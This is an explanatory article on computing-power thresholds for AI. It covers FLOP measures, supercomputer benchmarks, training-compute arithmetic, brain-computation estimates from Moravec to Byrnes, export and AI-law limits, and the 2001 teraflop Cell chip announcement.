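# Computing power thresholds for advanced AI, from the teraflop of 2001 to today's legal limits

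## What a teraflop measures and what AI needs from a computer

Computing power is the rate at which a computer does arithmetic. Engineers usually measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where a floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A one-teraflop machine performs a trillion of these operations every second. In 2001 about a dozen supercomputers could do that, and some forecasters took the prospect of cheap teraflop chips as a sign that hardware for human-level artificial intelligence (AI) was near. The United States has restricted exports of fast computers, and later of AI chips, according to their speed. Laws in Europe and America also place duties on companies whose AI models took more than a certain number of operations to produce. Hardware has kept getting faster since each of these thresholds was chosen.

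### Rates and totals

People use the word "flops" for both the speed of a machine, measured in FLOP/s, and the total computation in a job, such as producing one AI model, measured in FLOP. The total is the same whether the job takes a week on many machines or a century on one. Both units take the prefixes tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18).

A computer's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that sustains one teraflop for a year performs about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A total of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in American AI law, would take that machine about 3.2 million years. A million such machines would need a little over three years if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

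The petaflop-day, a common unit, measures a total amount of computation, though its name can be mistaken for a speed. It is the work a one-petaflop machine does in 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A one-teraflop machine would take a thousand days to do the same work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives its training figures in this unit.

### Why "a teraflop" is ambiguous

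Even as a measure of speed, a figure in teraflops means little unless the reader knows how it was obtained. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, since June 2026. TOP500 (2026) gives three correct figures for its speed: 2.736, 2.198 and 7.92 exaflops.

The 2.736 exaflops figure is LineShine's theoretical peak. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a peak as a paper computation, a sort of "speed of light" that no program on the machine will exceed. It is the number of processor cores multiplied by the clock rate and by the number of operations each core can complete per clock cycle. LineShine has 13.79 million cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, so its peak implies 128 operations per core per cycle.

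LineShine's operators measured its sustained speed of 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of the peak, by running the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large system of linear equations. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. The problem is very regular, so the processors seldom sit idle. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* warns that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. On HPCG, a test closer to scientific programs that spend much of their time moving data, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, which was one percent of its Linpack speed but still the best HPCG result in the world.

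The remaining figure, 7.92 exaflops, differs from the other two in precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes less time to move. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) explains that simulations in physics or chemistry need 64 bits for most of their data, whereas AI methods achieve the desired results with 32 bits and increasingly with fewer.

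Their benchmark is a mixed-precision version of Linpack. The computer finds a rough solution to the equations, doing most of the arithmetic at low precision, and then refines it until it meets the 64-bit standard of accuracy. The score is the operation count of an ordinary Linpack run divided by the time the new method took. Dongarra and Luszczek stress that this is not the traditional flop/s, because the machine performs different kinds of operation at different stages. LineShine's score of 7.92 exaflops means that it solves such a problem 3.6 times as fast as it would with 64-bit arithmetic.

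Which of two machines is faster can also depend on the measure. El Capitan, an American system that uses specialized accelerator chips, ranks second to LineShine. But TOP500 (2026) lists a higher peak for El Capitan, which is also more than twice as fast in mixed precision.

| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2.736 exaflops | 2.821 exaflops |
| Sustained on Linpack, 64-bit | 2.198 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
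| Mixed precision (HPL-MxP) | 7.92 exaflops | 16.7 exaflops |
| Data-heavy test (HPCG) | 0.022 exaflops | 0.017 exaflops |

The gap between precisions is far wider on AI chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of such chips, lists peaks for its current Rubin processor of 33 teraflops at 64 bits, 4,000 at 16 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits. A rack of 72 Rubin processors peaks at about 2.5 exaflops at 4 bits, more than LineShine sustains at 64 bits. At 64 bits the rack peaks at 2.4 petaflops, too little to make the TOP500. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops on Linpack to qualify in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

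The 64-bit figure also doesn't always rise from one generation to the next. NVIDIA's specifications for its HGX boards list 296 teraflops at 64 bits for eight B200 chips but only 10 for eight of the later B300 chips, although the B300 is faster at 4 bits. A single B300, on sale in 2026, therefore reaches roughly one teraflop at 64 bits and 13,500 at 4 bits. NVIDIA also quotes 200 teraflops for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, six times the chip's 64-bit figure above, because low-precision circuits can emulate 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's rules exclude such emulation.

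### Training and inference

A modern language model is a neural network, a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The computer runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

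Both work on tokens, the pieces that software cuts text into before a model processes it. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Two rules of thumb give the arithmetic:

- inference takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOP.

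The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the 6. After this forward pass, training needs a backward pass, in which the computer calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the network's intermediate results. Each of those two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is three times 2, or 6.

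Judged by arithmetic alone, a machine sustaining one teraflop is fast enough to run a small language model but far too slow to train it. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that must report their training compute, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, which would take the one-teraflop machine about 2,400 years. Running the finished model takes 7.6 billion FLOP per token, so the same machine could produce about 130 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit, much faster than anyone reads.

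The rules leave out some operations, including attention, in which a language model compares each token with the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the simple rule with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The simple rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Misapplying the rule causes larger errors. For example, many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only those.

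Newer training methods require additional computation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well, so training now includes a good deal of inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another for a reference model to evaluate them, and the usual training computation. The total is about 10 × parameters FLOP per token, instead of 6 × parameters.

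One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and utilization, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 300 teraflops. At 50 percent utilization, that is about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilization of 20 to 60 percent for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each with a peak close to one petaflop at 16 bits. At 40 percent utilization, a training total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken 67 days.

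The Commission tells companies to count every operation equally, whatever its precision in bits, so the same legal total can have very different hardware costs. One Rubin chip running at its peak would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, but about 90 years at 4 bits.

### Memory

A computer that can do arithmetic fast enough may still be unable to run a model, because the parameters have to fit in its memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 3.8-billion-parameter model needs 7.6 gigabytes and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes. Storing the parameters at 4 bits cuts this to a quarter but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

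Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, sets a separate limit. A marker in FLOP/s alone, such as the cheap teraflop chip, does not measure it. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every active parameter. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B fills about 203 gigabytes, which fits into the 288 gigabytes of a single Rubin chip. The chip reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so it can write at most about 95 tokens per second for one user, while its peak arithmetic speed would allow some 43,000. Companies that serve many users at once narrow this gap, since a single reading of the parameters can then yield one token for each user, but a person running a model alone at home cannot do that. Memory bandwidth also limits training, though to a lesser degree, and Erben and colleagues name data movement through memory as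 one reason utilization stays so far below 100 percent.

### Three uses of a threshold

Forecasters may treat an amount of computing power as a sign that something has become possible. They usually estimate how many operations per second a certain task or a human brain requires, then predict when machines that fast will reach a given price. Such a forecast can be wrong because the estimated requirement is wrong, or because the hardware arrives long before anyone knows how to program it.

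A government may use such an amount as a limit on what companies may sell. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a rule that required exporters to get a license to send computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. The usefulness of such a limit depends on whether buyers can get an equivalent machine elsewhere and whether the limit still separates unusual equipment from ordinary goods. It doesn't have to mark a speed at which computers become capable of something new.

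Lawmakers can also use a compute threshold to trigger legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP may still sell it, but must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties. Erben and colleagues call training compute a proxy for capability. Its main advantage is that a company can estimate it before the model exists. How well such a trigger works depends on how closely training compute tracks the risks that lawmakers have in mind.

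Forecasts based on the brain and limits on exports mostly concern computing speed, while the AI laws concern total computation. A slow machine can in principle reach any total if it runs long enough, and so can many machines that each fall below an export limit.

### What "routine" means

As hardware improves, a given speed tends to become routine, but "routine" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, a few institutions own machines that fast and use them for everyday work. A sustained exaflop at 64 bits is routine in this sense. Five computers had reached it by June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten systems in November.

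Many institutions own a computer that exceeds a petaflop, as all 500 machines on the November TOP500 list do. But a ranking of supercomputers is a poor guide to who owns AI hardware. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* quotes an estimate by TOP500 that five US companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

In the strongest sense, ordinary households own the machine, having bought it in a shop for games or office work. Renting a petaflop chip from a cloud company by the hour does not count, because the company still owns the chip.

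## Estimates of the computing power of the human brain

To estimate how much hardware human-like AI would need, forecasters usually started from the brain. It is the only system known to have human intelligence, so a computer that does as much useful work per second should be fast enough, provided someone can write the program. Since the 1970s, estimates of the brain's computing power have ranged from about 10^11 to 10^20 operations per second.

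### Moravec's three estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec took up the question of the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, while programming a computer to see in three dimensions. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, and stereo vision is only a small part of what a nervous system does. He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with the switching in computer circuits, and arrived at roughly 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers at the time used machines that performed about 10^6, so the estimate struck people as very pessimistic.

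Moravec used falling hardware prices to estimate when computers would reach this number. A transistor had cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, and Intel had begun to sell a whole computer on a chip. In 1974 he estimated that a million such chips, wired together, might reach 10^12 within ten years, for a few billion dollars and with an effort like the Apollo program. By the end of the decade he no longer expected such a program. He thought a supercomputer could reach that figure in about 20 years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on their supercomputers.

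In the mid-1980s he made a new estimate based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina performs 10^9 operations per second, then scaled this up by the number of neurons (nerve cells) to get 10^13 for the whole brain. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

For a book published in 1998, Moravec kept the retina figure but scaled it up by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This gave an estimate of 10^14, ten times his earlier one. His forecast still became more optimistic, because computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s. He now expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that level by about 2030.

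### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina suited this purpose because biologists understood it unusually well and robotics researchers had written programs that did something similar. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
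2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, or 10^8 for the image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which brings the total to 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 10^14.

The estimates of the 1980s and 1990s differ only in the fourth step. The earlier estimate scaled by neuron count, which gave a factor of about 10,000, and the later one scaled by volume. Scaling by volume is the weakest step in the later estimate, because it assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better emerged.

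Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of a group of a thousand neurons.

Moravec supported his estimate by comparing it with a chess computer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured the fraction independently, and a much larger brain estimate could have been matched by assuming a smaller one.

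Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected to the first step as well. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although Carlsmith suspects they use far more arithmetic than necessary. The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain could be 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Those factors give 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain using Moravec's retina figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 using the neural networks.

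### Counting signals between neurons

The other common method starts with synapses, the connections between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through its synapses. The method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes a neuron sends per second and by the operations needed to represent the effect of each spike, which gives the brain's total operations per second.

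In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which he rounded to 10^17. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound. He attributed the gap to redundancy. Many neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace the whole group with something simpler.

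Bostrom then projected how fast supercomputers would become. The fastest one in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for their own machines that fast.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2005) estimated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that simulating what each brain region does would take 10^16 calculations per second. He estimated that simulating the behavior of every neuron and connection would take 10^19, assuming 10^11 neurons, 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 signals per second and 10^3 calculations per signal. He based his forecast dates on the lower estimate and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

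In a 2007 book excerpted by the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall also reached 10^16 by counting neurons, connections and firings, but his best guess was about 10^13.5, midway between Moravec's two later figures on a logarithmic scale. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed around 2020. Hall added a third level of 10^11, the speed of a top personal computer in 2007, to represent the view of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing machines were adequate.

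Bostrom, Kurzweil and Hall started from about 100 signals per second per synapse. Carlsmith considered an average of 0.1 to 1 more plausible, which lowers the result by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the brain would handle 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second at its synapses. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would probably not push the total above that range.

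Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. An image-recognition program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to work about as fast as a person. Scaling that figure up to the whole brain, based on the share of the brain that might do the same job, gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though he describes some of his inputs as "very made-up". Another check uses the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit. Under that limit, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s.

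Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both figures are estimates of how much is sufficient. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer.

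Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He keeps Carlsmith's method but prefers 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He thinks the true requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them. By analogy, a program that used the brain's methods without imitating its cells would need much less computing. Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

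A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas connections in the brain are sparse. The commenter estimated that running a brain-like network on them would need about 10^17 FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth would also limit the card, and 10^14 synapses would need about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the brain's wiring, and that the brain stores far less information than its synapse count suggests. He first estimated that it stores at most 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed to people who have memorized thousands of books, but he did not change his figure of 75 percent.

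In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace of the forecasting group AI Impacts compared brains and computers by communication rather than arithmetic. She used a supercomputer test that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. Treating each spike at a synapse as one link followed, she estimated the brain's rate at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. The best supercomputer of the time reached 2.3 × 10^13. Grace expected the price of hardware that matched the brain on this test to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

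| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years |
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 by about 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Moravec's figure to a synapse count | 10^14 to 10^17 | Best supercomputers, 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 |
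| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation by region, or by neuron | 10^16 or 10^19 | $1,000 around 2023, for 10^16 |
| Hall, 2007 | Midpoint of Moravec's later figures | 10^13.5 | $1,000 around 2020 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | No date |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Spikes at synapses, one FLOP each | At most 10^14 | Probably a 2023 gaming PC |

Moravec counted computer instructions and Carlsmith floating-point operations. The two units differ by a small factor, which hardly matters beside ranges this wide.

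### The cost of a brain's worth of computers in 2002

In March 2002, a year after a teraflop chip for consumers was announced, Dani Eder calculated when a computer might become cheaper than a human professional. Eder (2002) had been tracking the price of Beowulf clusters, which are built from ordinary PCs, and another subscriber forwarded the message, *Hardware Progress*, to the mailing list for people who build them.

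Each PC for the cluster cost $710, including only $81 for the processor, $227 for memory, $214 for disks and $100 for networking. The processor ran at 1.3 billion cycles per second and, by Eder's estimate, completed 1.375 floating-point operations per cycle when a program used it efficiently. Each PC therefore delivered about 1.79 gigaflops (billions of FLOP/s), at $397 per gigaflop. Eder took 100 teraflops, the same as Moravec's 10^14, as an optimistic estimate for human-level AI. Reaching that would have taken about 56,000 PCs and cost $39.7 million.

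Eder calculated the break-even price from wages, putting the full cost of a technical professional at $120,000 a year and assuming that a computer could work five times as many productive hours. With five years to recover the cost, a buyer would break even at $3 million. The computer's price therefore had to fall by a factor of 13, and Eder expected planned improvements in chip manufacturing to achieve that within four years.

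Robert G. Brown, a physicist at Duke University, replied the same day that it was time to start on the software, which might take much longer than four years. In *Hardware Progress*, Brown (2002) saw intelligence as a problem of algorithms and thought existing computers might be intelligent already "if we only knew how". He also criticized the hardware figures, because slow memory would cut the ideal speed by a factor of four or more in real use, and a brain-like program would probably depend more on the network between the PCs than on their processors. Making up for a factor of four would raise the price from $39.7 million to about $159 million.

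Eder also left out the cost of electricity. If each PC drew 100 watts and power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 56,000 of them for five years would have cost nearly $25 million, eight times the break-even price.

The hardware still became cheap roughly on schedule. Eder's break-even price works out to $30 per gigaflop. Hall noted in the Foresight Institute article that by 2009 about $500 bought graphics hardware with a couple of teraflops, or roughly 25 cents per gigaflop. That figure covers only the card and assumes its peak speed, but it is far below Eder's price. Nobody then had a program that could use such a machine to replace a professional.

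### The forecasts against 2026 prices

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^12 operations per second in about 20 years, and the fastest machine of 1997 slightly exceeded that. He also forecast that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 by 2020 or 2030. According to Carlsmith, an NVIDIA V100 chip at about that price reached 10^14 in 2020.

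Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were also right. Bostrom recorded in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 by 2020.

Moravec's forecast of 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 by about 2030 is close to coming true. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, peaks at about 105 teraflops at 32 bits. 10^14 FLOP/s therefore costs about $1,900, or $3,800 at twice the list price. The card is at least twice as fast at 16 bits, so 10^14 FLOP/s costs less than $1,000 at list price. These prices exclude the rest of the computer.

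Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. He had fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil's curve gives 10^16 for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that his later data for that year fell short by two orders of magnitude, which puts the actual figure near 10^14, Moravec's target. For 2026 the curve gives 10^17. At list price, $1,000 worth of RTX 5090 provides about 5 × 10^13 at 32 bits. Even NVIDIA's highest figure for the card, a 4-bit speed that assumes the chip can skip many zeros, is only 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000.

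Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Graphics cards have much less memory for their speed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so 100 terabytes would take more than 3,000 of them, at a list price of over $6 million. A cheap machine in 2026 can match the brain's speed but not, by Moravec's standard, its memory. The shortfall matters less if Byrnes is right that the brain stores no more than 100 gigabytes of useful information, though even that would not fit on one RTX 5090.

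### Can such estimates date AI?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought hardware was the wrong thing to measure. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that he thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs enormous computation to match a person, its designers don't yet understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess programs, which examined millions of positions where a grandmaster examines few. He wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could predict when those would come.

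In an exchange about his 1998 paper, kept online by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by considering only conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. His best evidence is vision. A computer with 1 MIPS took seconds just to scan one image, and even a clever program cannot recognize something in a picture it has not had time to read. This sets a minimum speed, much lower than 10^14, for a robot that must see and react, but not for a program that only proves theorems.

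Moravec also attributed the slow progress of AI to a lack of computing power. Computers became cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations and stayed at about 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) dates the recovery to the 1990s, when the machines passed 100 MIPS and began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars. The timing fits his view, but programmers also had 30 years of new ideas by then, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

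Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, accepts that computing power grows predictably but denies that this growth can be used to predict when AI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know very little about the other two, and they would need to know both to predict the date. He also thinks an AI could need less computing power than the brain, because neurons are slow and noisy, and a chip that performs billions of steps one after another can use methods that neurons can't. Byrnes quotes his guess that human ingenuity might eventually fit general intelligence into a home computer from 1995, which by Moravec's figures ran at about 30 MIPS.

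Bostrom calculated that, with hardware improving exponentially, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move his date for sufficient hardware by only three to five years. Advanced AI could arrive later than the hardware. Bostrom saw no major breakthrough in general AI by March 2008, more than two years after Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's level, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

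Kurzweil forecast software separately. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he expected scientists to work out the brain's methods by studying it in ever finer detail. He predicted that computers would have both the hardware and the software to pass as human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. That date therefore also depends on progress in brain research, which is much harder to measure than the price of chips.

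Grace (2015) used Moravec's figure to calculate that hardware with the computing power of a brain became cheaper in about 2009 than a person paid $100 an hour. She wrote that if the figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates are of the speed needed to run a finished mind. In 1998, Moravec distinguished this from the speed needed to create one. He expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then to copy the trained programs into every robot.

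The ratio can be far higher than that. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training. Carlsmith notes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. More hardware can therefore do some of what McCarthy thought required new ideas, and forecasters have a reason to estimate training compute separately.

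The brain is a poor guide to how much training an AI would need. Byrnes observes that a person becomes an engineer in about 20 years, so training takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 600 times as much. Byrnes contrasts the human ratio of 20 with Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. An AI running at 10^14 FLOP/s would then need about 10^30 FLOP of training.

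If the first ratio is right, people could train a human-level AI on ordinary hardware that no government could trace. If the second is right, only a few organizations could train one. Byrnes suspects the difference may matter less than it seems, because a finished model would eventually leak, and adapting it takes far less computing than training a new one.

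## The teraflop consumer chip announced in 2001

The forecasters of the 1990s expected $1,000 or $10,000 to buy the computing power of a brain in the 2020s. On 12 March 2001 Sony Computer Entertainment, IBM and Toshiba announced a chip that seemed likely to bring that date forward, a "teraflop-class" processor for consumer products, code-named Cell. They planned to spend more than $400 million on it over five years. According to IT World Canada, up to 300 engineers would work on it at an IBM site in Austin, Texas. The chip would need circuits with features smaller than 0.1 micron, which no factory yet made commercially.

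Ken Kutaragi, the head of Sony Computer Entertainment, wanted the chip for more than the next PlayStation. He expected Cell chips in many devices to work together over the internet as one "supersystem" (Olavsrud, 2001, *Sony Spearheads Supercomputer-on-a-Chip Development*). Neither news report gives the precision of the promised teraflop or specifies whether it was a peak or a sustained speed.

The companies also promised consumer devices more powerful than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In floating-point arithmetic, a teraflop chip would be about 90 times as fast as Deep Blue's general-purpose part, a 30-processor IBM supercomputer that sustained about 11 gigaflops on Linpack. Deep Blue also had 480 chips that IBM had designed only for chess, which generated moves and scored positions without floating-point arithmetic. The whole machine examined an average of 126 million positions per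 second in its 1997 match against Kasparov. Moravec's rating of Deep Blue, which includes the chess chips' work, is 3 million MIPS, or three trillion instructions per second. By that measure, a one-teraflop chip would be slower than Deep Blue.

### "500 times faster"

Brian Atkins posted the news the same day to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform humanity. He was the director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that hoped to build an AI able to improve itself. In *Teraflops consumer chips by 2006*, Atkins (2001) wrote that the new chips would be over 500 times faster than the best Athlons or Pentium 4s, the leading PC processors of the day.

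The fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second. Its vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, could complete four 32-bit or two 64-bit operations per cycle. Its peak was therefore 6 gigaflops at 32 bits and 3 gigaflops at 64 bits. A teraflop is about 167 times the 32-bit peak and 333 times the 64-bit peak.

Atkins's ratio of 500 implies a PC that runs at about 2 gigaflops, close to the 1.79 gigaflops that Eder calculated a year later for a slightly slower processor running an efficient program. The ratio is therefore reasonable as a comparison between the new chip's peak speed and a PC's working speed. The ratio between their peak speeds at 32 bits would have been about a third of that.

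### From the chip to "true AI"

Atkins's post includes a comment attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow. Yudkowsky wrote that, if the news was true, a medium-sized research project should be able to buy enough computing power for "true AI" by 2005–2007. He added that this was "hardware rather than software - but still".

For the conclusion to follow, the chip had to arrive on time, at a consumer price, in a product that researchers could program. It also had to run AI programs at close to its rated speed. Most importantly, "true AI" had to be possible with the computing power such a project could afford, and Yudkowsky's comment gives no figure for how much it would need.

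Other estimates of the brain's computing power imply very different hardware costs. Bradbury (2002), in *TECH: 1 TFLOP computing for home gaming*, expected game consoles to reach about one teraflop by 2005 and put the brain at about a petaflop, or a thousand consoles. KurzweilAI's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) gave a range of 10 to 10,000 trillion operations per second, based on Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates. A project would need 10 to 10,000 teraflop chips to cover that range. At a few hundred dollars each, 10 chips would cost less than one researcher's salary, and 10,000 would cost several million dollars.

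A month later, Yudkowsky (2001) offered his own number in *Human-level software crossover date*. He started from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 20 billion neurons in some 200 million columns of about 100 each. He guessed that a column does the work of 20 computer instructions, a hundred times per second. That gives 4 × 10^11 instructions per second for the whole cortex, so by this estimate one Cell chip would have been more than enough.

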